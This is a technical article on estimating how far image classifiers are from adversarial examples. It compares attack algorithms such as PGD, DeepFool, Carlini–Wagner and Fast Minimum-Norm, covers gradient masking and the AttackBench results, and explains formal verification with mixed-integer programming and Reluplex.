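There is some doubt about whether the baseline minimised the right distance. Bastani and colleagues describe it as penalising the L-infinity size of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues, however, stated the problem in L2, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also note, and Tabacof and Valle do not specify a norm. If the tool minimised L2 size, its perturbations could be much larger than necessary in L-infinity. For a linear classifier with weights w, they would be too large by a factor of

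max|wᵢ| × ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂²

This factor is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value. With one weight of 10 and 783 weights of 1, it is about 9. Some of the new method's advantage might therefore come from minimising the same distance that the experiment measured. Another reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues complained that it included no check that the baseline worked correctly.

Bastani and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to move every pixel by the full 20 levels in the direction that most increases the loss. It found an adversarial example for only one of the 10,000 MNIST test images, while the linear program found 715 within the same limit. Because the method found so few, they left it out of the comparison. Carlini and Wagner explain that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest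 perturbation.

Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned LeNet to make it more robust. They computed an adversarial example for each training image, added these examples to the training set, and continued training at a lower learning rate. They did this for one or two rounds, using either the linear program or L-BFGS to produce the examples.

### Results on MNIST

The table gives the frequency and severity at 20 levels, as each method measured them.

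| Network | Clean accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned on L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Tuned on L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned on linear-program examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
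| Tuned on linear-program examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

For every network, the linear program found at least four times as many images with an adversarial example within 20 levels as the other method did. A reviewer asked Bastani and colleagues to justify their claim that finding more examples makes an estimate less biased. The claim holds if pixel values can be any real number, because then neither method can overstate the true frequency and the higher estimate must be closer to it. But MNIST images use whole numbers, and Bastani and colleagues found that rounding a perturbed image often restored its original label.

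Even the higher estimates may be far too low. Croce and colleagues measured a plainly trained convolutional network on MNIST and found errors within a distance of 0.1, or 25.5 levels, for at least 74% of images. Their network and threshold were different, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 74% and 7%.

Bastani and colleagues plotted cumulative curves in three panels, with the number of test images rather than their share on the vertical axis. Two panels compare the original LeNet with the two networks tuned for two rounds.

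In the panel with distances from L-BFGS, both tuned networks appear more robust than the original and similar to each other. Their curves cross, with the network tuned on linear-program examples lower at small ε and the one tuned on L-BFGS examples slightly lower near 20 levels. Accordingly, the table shows a lower frequency for the L-BFGS-tuned network (0.99% against 1.12%), but its adversarial examples are closer on average (10.9 levels against 12.2). The area under each curve up to 20 levels combines frequency and average distance. It is 0.090 levels for the L-BFGS-tuned network and 0.087 for the other, which reverses their order by frequency but leaves them nearly tied.

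In the panel with distances from the linear program, the curve at 20 levels reaches 715 images for the original network, 697 for the one tuned on L-BFGS examples and 503 for the one tuned on linear-program examples.

One reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues considered the full curves more informative than frequency and severity. Another noticed that severity can get worse when a network improves, and suggested averaging over all inputs while counting distances beyond ε as zero. The suggested score can also get worse when a network improves, falling from 10 to 2.5 in the earlier two-input example. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a short 2018 retelling by Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, leaves out severity and keeps the frequency and the two MNIST panels.

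### Results on CIFAR-10

The third panel compares the original network-in-network with a copy tuned for one round on linear-program examples. The tuned network's curve is slightly lower, especially at small ε. Frequency at 20 levels falls from 61.5% to 59.6%, severity rises from 2.82 to 3.88 levels, and the area under the curve up to 20 levels falls from about 10.6 to 9.6. Clean accuracy falls from 91.31% to 90.35%, but the curves do not show this loss because they measure distance from the predicted label. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network remained very prone to adversarial examples and that a significant improvement would need new techniques.

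The true curves were probably much higher. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network that Croce and colleagues trained plainly had errors within 2 levels for at least 91% of images, including the 25% or so that it misclassified without any perturbation. About 66% of images therefore had an adversarial example within 2 levels, a larger share than the linear program found within 20 levels on network-in-network. The low severity also suggests that the program often failed to find an example, because the distance averaged under 3 levels where it succeeded, yet it found nothing within 20 levels for 38.5% of images. Small regions would produce this pattern, since each would contain either a nearby border or none.

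Bastani and colleagues did not tune network-in-network on L-BFGS examples, so their evidence of overfitting to one attack comes only from MNIST.

### Did the tuned network overfit to L-BFGS?

Bastani and colleagues claim that the L-BFGS-tuned network overfitted, becoming resistant to the examples that L-BFGS finds but remaining vulnerable to others. L-BFGS found 132 vulnerable images before tuning and 99 after two rounds, a drop of a quarter. The linear program found 715 before tuning and 697 after two rounds, a drop of only 2.5%. The second round increased the linear program's count slightly, from 689 to 697, while the L-BFGS count continued to fall.

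The strongest evidence from this experiment is that a network's measured robustness depends on the algorithm used to find adversarial examples. On the network tuned with L-BFGS, the linear program found adversarial examples within 20 levels for 697 images, while L-BFGS found them for only 99. Testing this network only with L-BFGS, the same algorithm used to tune it, would have underestimated its adversarial frequency by a factor of at least seven.

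It is harder to show that the network tuned on linear-program examples is more robust. A reviewer objected that Bastani and colleagues still evaluated their own network with their own algorithm. At 20 levels, each method does measure the lowest frequency for the network tuned on its own examples. The linear program's counts are also lower bounds, so the true number of vulnerable images could be well above 503.

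The cross-check in the table partly answers this objection. Tuning on linear-program examples reduced the linear program's count by 30% and the L-BFGS count by 15%, from 132 to 112. About half of the relative improvement carried over to the other method, compared with about a tenth for the L-BFGS-tuned network. But a difference of 20 images is small, since its standard deviation would be about 16 if the two counts came from separate samples of images. The networks shared one test set, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but the paper doesn't give the image-by-image results needed to check. It also reports only one network for each setting.

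The training examples also differed in their score margins. To prevent rounding from restoring the original label, Bastani and colleagues required the target label to beat every other label by a minimum score. They set this margin at 3.0 for the linear program and 0.15 for L-BFGS, because L-BFGS found far fewer examples with a larger one. They also report that small margins improved robustness less. The linear program's examples were farther past the decision border, which alone could have made them more useful for training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the search algorithm from that of the margin.

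Measuring distances exactly would avoid the dispute over whose algorithm to trust. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), using a complete verifier on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They compared an ordinary version of the network with one trained against a multi-step attack, which improves a perturbation over several gradient steps. For the 35 pairs of an image and a target label that the verifier could solve on both versions, the mean L-infinity distance was 4.2 times as large after this training, rising from 0.039 to 0.165. Training against one attack therefore increased the true distances, at least for these few images on a very small network.

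### Collapse under single-step training

Later research found a much more severe form of overfitting to one attack. Multi-step attacks make adversarial training slow, so many researchers train against a single-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method. In what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training while still resisting the single-step one. According to *SORA* (2026), robustness to multi-step attacks can fall to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training set), while robustness to the single-step attack rises rapidly.

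Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at a threshold of 8/255. In a single epoch, robust accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches (a batch is the group of images used for one weight update). Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions, also fell from 0.82 to 0. By then the network was training on images that were no longer really adversarial. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single-step attack can produce.

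Pan also examined why training does not reverse the damage. The program kept a running average of past weights, which retained a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout the collapse. Pan measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness to the ten-step attack fell by 69–77%. Since the loss barely changed, minimizing it did almost nothing to move the network back toward the robust weights.

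The L-BFGS-tuned LeNet did not collapse in this way. Its robustness improved slightly as measured by the linear program, and it was tuned for only two rounds on precomputed examples, whereas single-step training creates new ones for every batch. But in both cases, measuring the network's robustness with the attack used in training was misleading. After each epoch, Pan's remedy tests the network on held-out images with a different attack, the ten-step one, and resets the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped too far. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented the collapse in all of Pan's runs.

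## Distances found by attacks

Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that proving an image has no adversarial example within some distance often requires too much computation, even for modestly sized networks. For larger networks, researchers usually estimate the adversarial distance with an attack, an algorithm that searches for a nearby image that the network misclassifies. Like the 2016 linear program, an attack can overstate the distance but never understate it, so the measured cumulative curve can make the network look more robust than it is.

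### Why attacks give upper bounds

Suppose that an attack on image x returns a mislabelled image whose largest pixel change is d(x). An adversarial example then exists at distance d(x), so the nearest one is no farther away, and ρ(x) ≤ d(x). If the attack finds nothing, we can set d(x) to infinity and the inequality still holds. Every image with d(x) ≤ ε therefore also has ρ(x) ≤ ε, so at every threshold

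Pr[d(x) ≤ ε] ≤ Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε] = F(ε)

The two sides differ by the share of images that have an adversarial example within ε but for which the attack found none that close. This share can vary with the network and with ε. Carlini and Wagner warn that an upper bound may not be useful if the attack is weak and often fails.

The bound holds only if the perturbed image is a valid input, so its pixels must have whole levels. Rounding them can undo the attack, as it often did in the 2016 experiment. Carlini and Wagner round every pixel and, if the attack then fails, change one pixel value at a time until it works again. This repair never failed in their experiments.

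### Attacks with a fixed limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common attack for L-infinity distance. The evaluator chooses ε, and the attack searches for the perturbation within ε that gives the highest loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. PGD often starts at a random point within ε of the original image. At each step it moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then limits each change to at most ε and each pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.

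One run of PGD shows only whether it found an error within ε, so running it over the test set at a fixed ε gives one point on the curve. The same is true of AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with preset settings. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how close it came to the worst case, so a high robust accuracy may reflect either a robust network or a weak attack.

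An evaluator can estimate distances by repeating the attack over a grid of limits or by running a binary search for each image. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) start the search at 1/255 (one level). They double the limit after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one limit that fails and one that succeeds, and then repeatedly test the midpoint. For an image with a true distance of 5.3 levels, a perfect attack would fail at 1, 2 and 4 and succeed at 8. It would then succeed at 6, fail at 5, succeed at 5.5, fail at 5.25, and succeed at 5.375 and 5.3125. These ten runs narrow the distance to an interval a sixteenth of a level wide.

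A real attack may fail at one limit even if it succeeds at a smaller one, and a single failure of this kind can send the search towards limits that are too large. The result is still an upper bound on the distance, but a looser one. The ten runs must also share the available computation. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward passes (which compute the scores) and backward passes (which compute the gradient) separately. This leaves about 100 gradient steps for each run.

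Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The evaluator runs the attack once per image and sorts the distances to get the whole curve. For this reason, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, consider these attacks better suited to measuring robustness.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current image and applies the distance formula for linear classifiers to that approximation.

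For each wrong label, the program computes the margin m, which is the original label's score minus the wrong label's score, and the gradient g of this margin with respect to the pixels. The estimated distance to that label's border is m/‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. The program picks the label with the smallest estimate and moves every pixel by that amount in the direction that lowers the margin:

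xᵢ ← xᵢ − (m / ‖g‖₁) · sign(gᵢ)

DeepFool then recomputes the margins and gradients at the new image and repeats the step until the label changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the border, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues finally enlarge the whole perturbation by 2%.

For example, the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.2) has a margin of 0.34 under a classifier with the margin x₁² + x₂ − 0.5. The gradient there is (1.6, 1), so the first step lowers both pixels by 0.34/(1.6 + 1), about 0.131. At the new point (0.669, 0.069), the margin is 0.017 and the gradient is (1.338, 1), so the second step lowers both pixels by another 0.007. The total change is 0.1381, which matches the true distance to four decimal places. The 2% enlargement then moves the image across the decision boundary and gives a returned distance of about 0.141.

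DeepFool can also miss the nearest border. On the one-pixel ReLU network described earlier, it makes the same mistake as the linear program and returns a distance of about 0.3 instead of 0.18. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool mainly with L2 distance, dividing each perturbation's length by the length of the image. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.023 with DeepFool, 0.024 with the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues and 0.12 with the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50. The comparison is unfair to the fast gradient sign method because they used the same ε for every image, chosen so that 90% of images were misclassified. Many of those images would have been misclassified with a smaller ε.

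### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner search for adversarial examples by minimising a single objective with two terms. The first is positive until the network outputs a chosen target label, and the second grows with the size of the perturbation. Gradient descent works poorly when the second term is the L-infinity norm, because the norm depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the next step reduces the first change but may let the second grow to 0.50, and the two can then swap places indefinitely.

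Their solution is to penalise every change larger than a threshold τ, so that all large changes shrink together:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

Here δ is the perturbation, and f is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target label's score, or zero if the target label has the highest score. The published formula has δᵢ instead of |δᵢ|, which is presumably a mistake because it would leave large negative changes unpenalised. The threshold τ starts at 1. If gradient descent finds a solution in which every change is below τ, the program multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution; otherwise it stops. Reducing τ from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 reductions.

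The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the optimiser makes little progress towards changing the label, and if it is too large, the first steps move quickly towards the target label regardless of the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner start with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds.

The L-infinity results in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" only partly support its claim that its attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every distance measure and data set. Trying every wrong label and keeping the closest result gave a mean distance of 0.13 on MNIST, against 0.14 for the iterative gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the older method found closer examples, with a mean of 0.0078 against 0.0092. The new attack had a clearer advantage in reaching the hardest target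 label on CIFAR-10, where its mean was 0.019 against 0.023.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

Fast Minimum-Norm, an attack by Pintor and colleagues, alternates between adjusting the limit ε and adjusting the perturbation with PGD's steps.

The rule for ε depends on what the attack has found so far:

- If it has never found an adversarial example, it sets ε to the current perturbation's size plus m/‖g‖₁, the same estimate of the remaining distance that DeepFool uses.
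- If the current image is adversarial, it shrinks ε by a small fraction γ, and never lets ε exceed the size of the best perturbation so far.
- If the current image is not adversarial but an earlier one was, it enlarges ε by the fraction γ.

The attack then takes one gradient step that lowers the margin, limits every pixel change to ε and keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Both γ and the step size shrink during the run, so the oscillations around the border become smaller. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, instead starts with an infinite ε so that the first steps are unconstrained.

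Suppose the true distance is 10 levels and the gradient steps find an adversarial example whenever one exists within the limit ε. The attack succeeds at 12 and shrinks ε by 10% to 10.8, then succeeds again and shrinks it to 9.72, where it fails. It enlarges ε by 5% to 10.21 and succeeds, fails after a 3% cut to 9.90, and succeeds after a 2% increase to 10.10, which is now the best distance. In practice the attack takes only one gradient step at each limit, so an early failure may only mean that it needs more steps. The attack can also settle at a point on the border that is closer than the border points around it but not the closest overall.

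### Starting from the other side of the border

The attacks described so far usually start at or near the original image, where the gradient may be a poor guide to the border. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that starts from a distant image that already has a wrong label. A binary search between the two images finds a point on the border, and the attack then follows the border towards the original. At each step it treats the border as locally flat and solves a small optimisation problem to find the move that most reduces the distance.

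They compared this attack with PGD on six networks, tuning the settings of both. On an ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 0.0006, accuracy was 51.0% under PGD and 37.0% under their attack. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.33, the accuracies were 60.1% and 49.1%, respectively. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 14% of images on the first network and 11% on the second. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.03, the accuracies were almost the same, 57.1% and 57.0%. An evaluator who used only PGD to compare these networks would have measured a curve that was much too low for some and perhaps nearly right for others.

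### The smallest distance for each image

Since every attack gives an upper bound on the distance, the smallest of several bounds is also an upper bound and is at least as tight as each of them. If attacks 1 to n find distances d₁(x) to dₙ(x), then

ρ(x) ≤ min(d₁(x), …, dₙ(x)) ≤ dⱼ(x) for every attack j

Adding an attack can therefore raise the measured curve towards the true one but never above it. Here are invented distances, in 255ths, for two attacks on three images:

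| Image | Attack P | Attack Q | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

At ε = 8, each attack succeeds on only one image, so using the better attack for the whole test set would give a robust accuracy of 2/3. Taking the smaller distance for each image shows that the attacks together succeed on two of the three, so robust accuracy is at most 1/3. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image calculation. It also avoids unhelpful conclusions, such as one network being more robust to attack P and another to attack Q.

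The gain from applying several attacks depends on how different they are. Carlini and colleagues see little use in applying both PGD and the basic iterative method, which differ mainly in PGD's random start.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail even when adversarial examples exist nearby. A simple way to produce it is to multiply all of a network's output scores by 100. The highest score stays the highest, so every image keeps its predicted label and every adversarial distance stays the same, but PGD with cross-entropy loss may stop working.

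In a network with two labels, for example, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities and assigns the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is this probability times the gradient of the margin, with its sign reversed. If m is 5, the probability is 0.0067, which is large enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign. After the scores are multiplied by 100, m is 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that a standard 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD does not move.

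An attack that uses the margin directly avoids this problem. Multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies both m and ‖g‖₁ by 100, so DeepFool's step m/‖g‖₁ stays the same.

Defensive distillation is a published defence that trains a network with its scores divided by a constant called the temperature, often 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the scores summed to 482 on average in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. The gradients of the distilled network's softmax outputs were almost always zero, so the L-BFGS attack with its usual loss made no progress. Dividing the scores by 100 again, or using a loss based on the scores themselves, made the attack work.

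In the original tests of this defence on MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 reduced an attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. But when Carlini and Wagner trained networks at various temperatures and used their own attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and mean L2 distance. Their L-infinity attack succeeded on every image. The mean distance to the closest wrong label was 0.14 for the distilled MNIST network and 0.13 for the ordinary one.

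The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100, and they could not explain why.

### Checks for a failing attack

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal when an attack is failing. One is that the attack's success rate must never fall as ε grows, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Minimum-norm attacks always pass this check, since the cumulative curve of any list of distances never falls. The check is informative when the evaluator runs a fixed-limit attack separately at each ε.

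The success rate of a perfect attack must also reach 100% once ε is large enough, unless the network gives every image the same label. At ε = 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same solid grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. At ε = 1, an adversary can replace any image with any other, including one that the network labels differently from the original's true class.

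*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence against adversarial examples, that failed both checks. In the published tests, an attack on MNIST succeeded on 20% of images at a limit of 0.75 but on fewer than 10% at 1.0. A new attack later reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero.

Other checks compare attacks with one another:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as a single-step attack, and doubling the number of steps should not increase its success rate.
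- A white-box attack, which can use the network's weights and gradients, should do better than a black-box attack, which sees only the outputs.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where the main attack found none.
- Adversarial examples made for a similar, undefended network should work less often than ones made for the network under test.

Carlini and colleagues advise comparing white-box and black-box attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can do well on average and still fail on images where the black-box attack succeeds. They expect that 100 to 1,000 steps will usually be enough for white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255, but cite a case that needed a million.

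An attack can pass these checks and still miss many adversarial examples. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that a 40-step PGD attack reduced a defended network's accuracy to 44.8% at 8/255, 26.6% at 16/255, 14.7% at 32/255 and 8.1% at 64/255. Accuracy was 76.8% under a single-step attack and 70.1% on adversarial examples from another network, and 100,000 random samples per image found no new adversarial examples. These results are what the checks require, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.4%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 5.4% of images. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

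### How far common attacks fall short

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. They report 815 experiments in total, but their counts of 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet add up to 650.

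Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image. AttackBench counts them with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack has used its budget, the wrapper outputs the correct label and zero gradients, so the program can finish but can't find new adversarial examples. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example from the run, because some implementations return the last one they try, even if an earlier one was closer.

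The benchmark scores an attack by comparing its curve with the one obtained by taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Let ρ₀ be the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest limit at which this combined curve reaches zero accuracy. If A is the area under one attack's accuracy curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* the same area for the combined curve, the score is

(ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

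Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality, and Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index. It is 1 if the attack matches the best distance on every image and 0 if it finds nothing closer than ε₀. The numerator is the average amount by which the attack's distances fall short of ε₀, with the sum leaving out images that the network already misclassifies. In the three-image example, ε₀ is 9. The best distances fall short of it by 5, 3 and 0, a total of 8. Attack P's shortfalls are 5, 0 and 0, so it scores 5/8, or 0.625, while attack Q scores 3/8, or 0.375.

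One very robust image can raise every attack's score. If we add a fourth image for which both attacks find a distance of 59, ε₀ rises to 59 and the scores of P and Q become 0.96 and 0.95, even though their errors on the first three images have not changed. A score near 1 therefore does not guarantee small errors on typical images.

The next table gives L-infinity scores on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The first column is the average over the five networks. The "masked" network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its gradients unreliable.

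| Attack (library) | Average | Undefended network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD (original) | 97.6 | 99.5 | 94.7 |
| Auto-PGD (original) | 97.5 | 99.0 | 93.2 |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 93.2 | 96.9 | 81.9 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm (AdvLib) | 90.4 | 96.9 | 81.1 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (AdvLib) | 78.3 | 97.7 | 0.6 |
| Fast gradient sign (Foolbox) | 62.9 | 56.2 | 51.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner (ART) | 62.4 | 42.3 | 57.9 |
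| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 46.8 | 67.0 | 0.9 |
| Brendel–Bethge (Foolbox) | 32.0 | 3.9 | 6.6 |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its targeted version tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result. Both are fixed-limit attacks, but with the search over ε they did better on average than every minimum-norm attack. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD scored 99.2% and Fast Minimum-Norm about 98%.

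An attack can have a high success rate and still greatly overestimate distances. On the masked network, Fast Adaptive Boundary, which also approximates the border with a plane, found an adversarial example for 99.9% of images but scored only 0.6%, because almost all of its examples were much farther away than necessary. It would pass the check that success reaches 100%, but the resulting curve would make the network look far more robust than it is.

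Some low scores are probably due more to the budget or the software than to the method. Carlini and Wagner's experiments used 10,000 gradient steps for each value of c, while AttackBench allows about 1,000 in total. The Brendel–Bethge attack, the border-following method described above, succeeded on 7.7% of images on the undefended network. It made 751 forward passes per image there but only 17 backward passes, and seems to have used most of its budget looking for a starting point. On an adversarially trained network, where it made 634 backward passes, it scored 90.7%.

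Different implementations of the same attack can give very different distances. Auto-PGD averaged 97.5% in its original version but 77.5% in the ART library. By default, ART restarts the attack from five random points instead of one, so it uses up the budget before reaching small values of ε. On ImageNet, the original version scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant.

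At least one low-ranked result looks wrong. TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD has a score of 66% on the undefended network, although it made only one forward pass per image and succeeded on 5.2% of images. A single pass could have found only images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, so by definition the score should be zero.

No attack reached an average of 100%, so even the best one missed closer adversarial examples that others found. Scionis and colleagues have since combined minimum-norm attacks into ensembles that draw on these differences within a fixed budget. The index compares each attack only with the best results from the pool, so the true distances may be smaller than any attack found. Pintor and colleagues point out that most attacks are small variations on the same technique and tend to fail together. When they do, an attack could score highly and still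 greatly overestimate the distances.

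## Distances bounded by formal verification

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example within ε even when one exists. Proving that none exists requires accounting for every image within ε, and there are far too many to test individually. A verifier represents the network and the allowed perturbations as equations and inequalities, then tries to prove that no image satisfying them receives a wrong label. The largest ε for which it succeeds is a lower bound on the adversarial distance. This bound and the upper bound from an attack give an interval that contains the distance.

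### A ReLU with a binary variable

The 2016 linear program fixed in advance which ReLUs were active, so it searched only one region of images. A mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers (here 0 or 1), leaves those choices open.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each ReLU in this way. Let z be the unit's input and h its output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The binary variable a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four inequalities then replace h = max(0, z):

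h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·a, h ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

If a is 0, the third inequality forces h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a is 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. In either case, the bounds L and U keep the remaining inequality from excluding a valid value.

The one-pixel network used earlier to illustrate the 2016 method has one unit, h = max(0, x − 0.5), and the score x − 0.1 − 6h. Its label changes when the score reaches zero. Since x lies between 0 and 1, the unit's input lies between L = −0.5 and U = 0.5, and the last two inequalities are h ≤ 0.5a and h ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − a). Starting from x = 0.4, the program minimises t subject to these constraints, a score of at most zero, and a pixel change of at most t. With a = 0, the nearest solution is x = 0.1, at distance 0.3. With a = 1, it is x = 0.58, at distance 0.18. The program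 returns the smaller value, which is the true distance. The 2016 method covered only the case a = 0.

Solvers use a procedure called branch and bound, which rarely needs to try every combination of active and inactive units. The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose answer cannot exceed the true distance. If some a comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into one branch with a = 0 and another with a = 1. It drops any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to an adversarial example it has already found.

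Tight values of L and U matter because they can reduce the number of binary variables. If U is at most 0, the unit is inactive for every allowed image, and if L is at least 0, it is always active. Such a "stable" unit is linear and needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest and highest possible values of the previous layer. They use slower linear programs only for units whose sign is still undecided.

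### One minimisation or many yes/no questions

A solver can minimise the distance directly, as in the one-pixel example, or it can check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance ε and repeat the check for other values of ε. Binary search can choose these values because a network that is robust at one ε is also robust at every smaller one.

For the one-pixel network, the 2016 method gives a starting upper bound of 0.3. The verifier proves the image safe at 0.15, then finds adversarial examples at 0.225 and 0.1875, then proves the image safe at 0.16875. These four results narrow the distance to between 0.169 and 0.188.

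Each yes/no question covers a smaller set of images than the direct minimisation, so L and U are tighter and more units are stable. At ε = 0.1, for example, x never exceeds 0.5, so the unit is always inactive and the question needs no binary variable. If time runs out during a binary search, the last proved value and the last adversarial example still bracket the distance. A direct minimisation can do the same if the solver reports its current bounds when it stops.

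### Why exact distances are hard to compute

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an early complete verifier in *Reluplex* (2017) and proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody has found a fast method of solving any of these problems, and a fast method for one would also solve thousands of others.

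A small construction shows why exact verification is hard. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and let each variable be a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The ReLU max(0, r − p − q) is 0 if this clause is true and 1 if it is false. For each pixel x, the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let the network's score be the sum of all these terms, and let its label change when the score reaches zero, which happens only if every pixel is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. An image with every pixel at 0.5 then has an adversarial example within distance 0.5 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

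Approximating the distance can also be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true L1 distance, where n is the number of units. Their theorem does not cover L-infinity distance. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so a trained network may be much easier to verify than one built from a logical formula.

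### Provably smallest adversarial examples

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, which made it possible to measure how much farther away the examples found by an attack are. They paired each of ten MNIST images with its nine wrong labels, which gave 90 pairs for each of two small networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. For each pair, they started from the example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and ran a binary search until the interval containing the minimum distance was narrower than 0.001.

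Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In the finished cases, the attack came within about 12% of the exact distance on average, on both networks. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 on the ordinary network and 0.211 on the adversarially trained one, compared with exact means of 0.038 and 0.193. The percentage gap did not grow with adversarial training, although it should have if the training had only made the attack worse.

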